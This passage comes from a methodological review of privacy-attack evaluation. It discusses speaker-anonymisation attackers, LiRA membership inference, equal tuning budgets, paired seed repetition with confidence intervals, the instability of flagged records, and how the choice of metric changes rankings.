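C1 computes the new voice from the old one by a fixed rule, so each training speaker always receives nearly the same new voice. The attacker's network can succeed in training by memorising which new voice belongs to which person. This doesn't help it recognise other speakers, especially as the attacker's copy of C1 follows a different rule. Panariello and colleagues instead gave every training recording a randomly chosen voice, so the network could no longer rely on memorising and had to learn traits that survive anonymisation. They confirmed the explanation with a version of B3 that gives each speaker one fixed voice. The EER was 44.78% when the attacker trained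 on that version's output and 27.31% when the attacker trained on ordinary B3 output.

Franzreb and three co-authors (2025) describe a related failure. The standard evaluation often overestimates privacy when an anonymiser picks a new voice of the speaker's gender, although revealing the gender should make the speaker easier to find. They suspected that traits of the new voice confuse the attacker, and training the attacker to ignore them made the estimates more reliable.

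Panariello and colleagues also propose a way to spot faulty evaluations. They set aside 10% of the attacker's training data and compare the EER on it with the EER on the test data. The held-out EER is always lower, because the network was trained on the same speakers, but a very large gap suggests that the network has learned something that does not carry over to the test data. For the attacker trained on B3, the EER was 11% on the held-out data and 27% on test speech from B3. On speech from one of the other anonymisers, the figures were 10% and 44%. The check flagged all the faulty evaluations in the paper, but the reference line for a normal gap is based on only a handful of anonymisers. The check would also miss an attacker that is too weak, because it does badly on both sets.

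More data of the same kind would probably not have helped much. Franzreb, Das and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimizing the Dataset for the Privacy Evaluation of Speaker Anonymizers* that they could remove 20% of an attacker's training data with minimal loss of strength. This suggests that the usual training set is large enough for the usual attacker, though a larger network might still benefit from more data.

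Pretraining made a bigger difference. In the Attacker Challenge, the best entries lowered the standard attacker's EER by 7 to 18 points, and Tomashenko and colleagues conclude that earlier tests had overestimated the anonymisers. The team that did best against six of the seven systems started from a speaker recognition network pretrained on other recordings. Pretraining is part of an attack's budget, so this result does not show that the team found a new signal.

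The text attack by Gaznepoglu and colleagues needed pretraining, because they could not get BERT's architecture to converge from random weights. Their first experiments with word-count methods also failed, and if they had stopped there, they might have concluded that the words were harmless.

### Equal tuning

Most attacks have settings that the experimenter has to choose, such as the learning rate. The more values the experimenter tries, the higher the best score will be, even if the choice makes no real difference.

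Suppose the settings make no difference and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 5 trials will be about 2.3 points above average, and the best of 20 about 3.7. An attack with 20 trials would then appear to beat a baseline run once by about 3.7 points, which is more than the 3 points that the signal contributed in the invented attack. This false lead disappears when the winner is retrained and tested on fresh data.

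If the settings do matter, some of the lead will survive retraining. It is then real, but it comes from the tuning budget. A simple procedure deals with both problems:

1. Before the first run, fix the number of tuning trials, the range of settings and the validation score that will decide between them.
2. Give every arm that number of trials, including the baseline and all the controls.
3. Choose each arm's settings and stopping point on validation data.
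4. Retrain the chosen versions with new random seeds and score them once on the test data.

The second step is the easiest to get wrong. The new attack has usually had months of informal tuning before the official count begins, while the baseline starts from its published settings. Restarting the search for every arm, over equally wide ranges, reduces this advantage. Copying the full attack's settings to the control is also unfair, because the control lacks the signal and its best settings may differ.

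Giving both arms the same number of tuning trials can also put the full attack at a disadvantage. If the attack has two settings that the control lacks, 20 trials cover its search space more sparsely than the control's. Reporting each arm's best validated result after 5, 10 and 20 trials shows whether either is still improving.

One arm may converge more slowly than the other, so the gap between them can depend on training time. If the full attack leads by 3 points after 10,000 steps and by half a point after 50,000, the signal mainly makes training faster. An experimenter who stopped at 10,000 steps would mistake this for a difference in what the attacks can learn. It is best to report both the score at equal steps and the score after each arm has stopped improving on validation data.

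The decision threshold is also a setting, and many evaluations set it using the test labels. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects LiRA, which compares a record's score with its scores under shadow models. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001%. With about 25,000 non-members, that rate allows only 0.25 false positives, so a threshold set on the test labels allows none. Every version of the attack then has 100% precision (the share of flagged records that are members) by construction.

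A real attacker has to set the threshold using the shadow models. Jebreel and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 models trained with strong measures against overfitting, and assumed that one candidate in ten was a member. The precision of four versions of LiRA then ranged from 37% to 84%. Choosing the threshold on the test data had exaggerated the precision of all four and hidden the differences between them.

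### Repeating the whole run

Even with equal tuning, two runs of the same attack rarely get the same score. The initial weights differ, and so does the order of the training examples. In the invented attack, the full version was right 71% of the time and the matched control 68%. To find out whether the 3 points could be chance, the experimenter repeats both arms several times and pairs the runs, so that each pair shares a target model, a data split and a random seed. With n pairs, a mean difference d and a standard deviation s between the differences, the 95% interval is

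d ± t · s/√n

The multiplier t depends on the number of pairs, n. Suppose the mean gain is 3 points and the standard deviation of the paired differences, s, is 2.5 points. With five pairs, t = 2.78 and the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 6.1, so the gain could be zero. With twenty pairs, t = 2.09 and the interval runs from about 1.8 to 4.2, which excludes zero.

Pairing helps because an easy target model raises both arms' scores, so its effect drops out of the difference. If each arm's score varies by 4 points from run to run, five unpaired runs per arm would give an interval for the difference from about −2.8 to 8.8 points.

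Five pairs are also too few to estimate s well. The 95% interval for s would run from about 1.5 to 7.2 points, so a pilot study of that size is a poor guide to how many runs the full study needs. The experimenter should still fix the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the interval for the difference excludes zero makes a false positive much more likely.

Many papers calculate the interval from test examples instead. If each arm runs once on 10,000 records, the usual formula gives 3 points plus or minus 1.3, and with a million records the margin would be 0.13. These intervals look conclusive, but they describe only the two trained classifiers that made the guesses. If one of them had a lucky start, that luck affects all its guesses, and testing on more records only measures the luck more precisely. A claim about the signal is about what happens when someone trains the attack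 again, so the sample size should be the number of trained runs.

A study needs enough test examples as well as enough runs, because repeating runs on the same six people or the same 29 speakers cannot show whether the result holds for others.

Opoku and Banahene followed this rule in another experiment with *CleanScore*. They planted benchmark questions in the training data of two small language models and trained each model with ten seeds. They averaged the advantage on the published wording over all the questions to get one number per run, then subtracted the number for a paired run that had trained on similar questions instead.

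| Model | Mean effect (points) | 95% interval | Seeds with a positive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 2.0 | 0.6 to 3.4 | 9 of 10 |
| Qwen 2.5-0.5B | 4.3 | −1.8 to 10.4 | 7 of 10 |

Qwen showed the larger effect, but that effect is less certain because Qwen's results varied about four times as much from seed to seed as the other model family's. Opoku and Banahene had chosen Qwen as their main model before the experiment, and they report detecting the planted questions in only one of the two families. If Qwen's mean and spread stayed the same, about 18 seeds would be enough to exclude an effect of zero.

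### Which records an attack finds

An attack's overall score can be stable while the records it flags change. Jebreel and colleagues ran LiRA twelve times on CIFAR-10 with identical settings but different seeds, training 256 shadow models each time. They compared the sets of records that each run flagged at the 0.001% false-positive rate, and measured agreement as the number of records flagged in every run divided by the number flagged in at least one run.

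Agreement between two runs averaged about 50%. Across all twelve runs it was 7.6%, with 367 records flagged every time and 4,833 at least once. That figure is low partly because adding runs can only shrink the first group and enlarge the second, so the pairwise figures are a better guide to the reliability of a single run. On average, a run flagged about 1,550 records, and another run flagged about 62% of them again.

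That is still too unstable for an auditor who wants a definitive list of people to protect. Ranking records by LiRA's score works better. With this ranking, 368 records were in the top 2.24% in all twelve runs, almost the same number as before, but only 2,280 were there in at least one run. Most of the records that dropped out of the top group in some runs fell just below the cut-off.

The instability also affects claims that a new attack finds different members from an old one. Two runs of the old attack would also find different members, so the comparison needs the overlap between those runs as a baseline. Suri and colleagues' comparison of their Hessian-based attack with LiRA largely avoids this objection. The two attacks agreed less often than they would by chance, and random variation alone should not push agreement below that level.

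### Choice of metric

Niu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Different Membership Inference Attacks with a Comprehensive Benchmark*, tested 15 attacks under the same conditions. These are the results for six of them on one version of CIFAR-100:

| Attack | Accuracy | AUC | Members found at 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 98.50% | 0.025 | 0.00% |
| Top two probabilities plus true label | 96.38% | 0.960 | 0.12% |
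| Privacy risk scores | 89.40% | 0.225 | 0.00% |
| Neural classifier | 73.06% | 0.846 | 0.26% |
| LiRA | 53.54% | 0.456 | 0.74% |
| Positive predictive value | 51.56% | 0.012 | 0.63% |

The loss threshold ranks first among all 15 attacks on accuracy, while LiRA ranks first at the low false-positive rate. A paper could name either one as the best attack by choosing which metric to rank by.

However, some of these numbers look wrong. An attack that is right 98.5% of the time should have an AUC near 1, but an AUC of 0.025 means it ranks the records almost perfectly backwards. A reversed sign in the calculation would explain both this and why the attack finds no members at the low rate. LiRA's AUC is also below chance here, although Jebreel and colleagues measured 0.883 on ordinary CIFAR-100 models. The target models differ, but the benchmark may also have trained LiRA poorly.

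The last column is also weak because the test set had at most 1,000 non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.01% allows no false positives. LiRA leads the positive-predictive-value attack by about one member in a thousand. Ranking the attacks on such a small difference would require many more records.

Jebreel and colleagues give a cleaner example from CIFAR-10. A single global threshold had a higher AUC (0.600) than the version of LiRA that uses only shadow models trained without the record (0.556). But at a 0.1% false-positive rate, the global threshold found only 0.1% of members, no better than chance, while LiRA found 3.3%. Both results are averages over 256 target models, and the gaps between the attacks are several times the spread between models.

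In voice anonymisation, a mean EER can hide how poorly some speakers are protected. The text attack's mean of 35% includes the speaker with an EER of 1.60%. An EER of 50% is already perfect protection, but some speakers can score higher, which offsets the low EERs in the average. With one anonymiser, one speaker's EER was 73%. Gaznepoglu and colleagues suggest counting anything above 50% as 50% before averaging. This removes the offset but introduces a small bias, because even if every speaker were perfectly protected, some EERs would fall below 50% by chance, and the capped high ones would no longer balance them. Publishing each speaker's EER avoids both problems.

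*Linkage-Based Adversarial Framework for Voice Privacy Evaluation* (Šterns, Bäckstrom and colleagues, 2026) separates the attack from the metric. Researchers first run the attack and record the similarity score for every pair of recordings, in one list for same-speaker pairs and another for different-speaker pairs. Anyone with the two lists can later calculate the equal error rate (EER) or a different metric without the original recordings or the attack model. The same practice would let readers of a membership inference paper check whether its ranking of attacks depends on the choice of metric.
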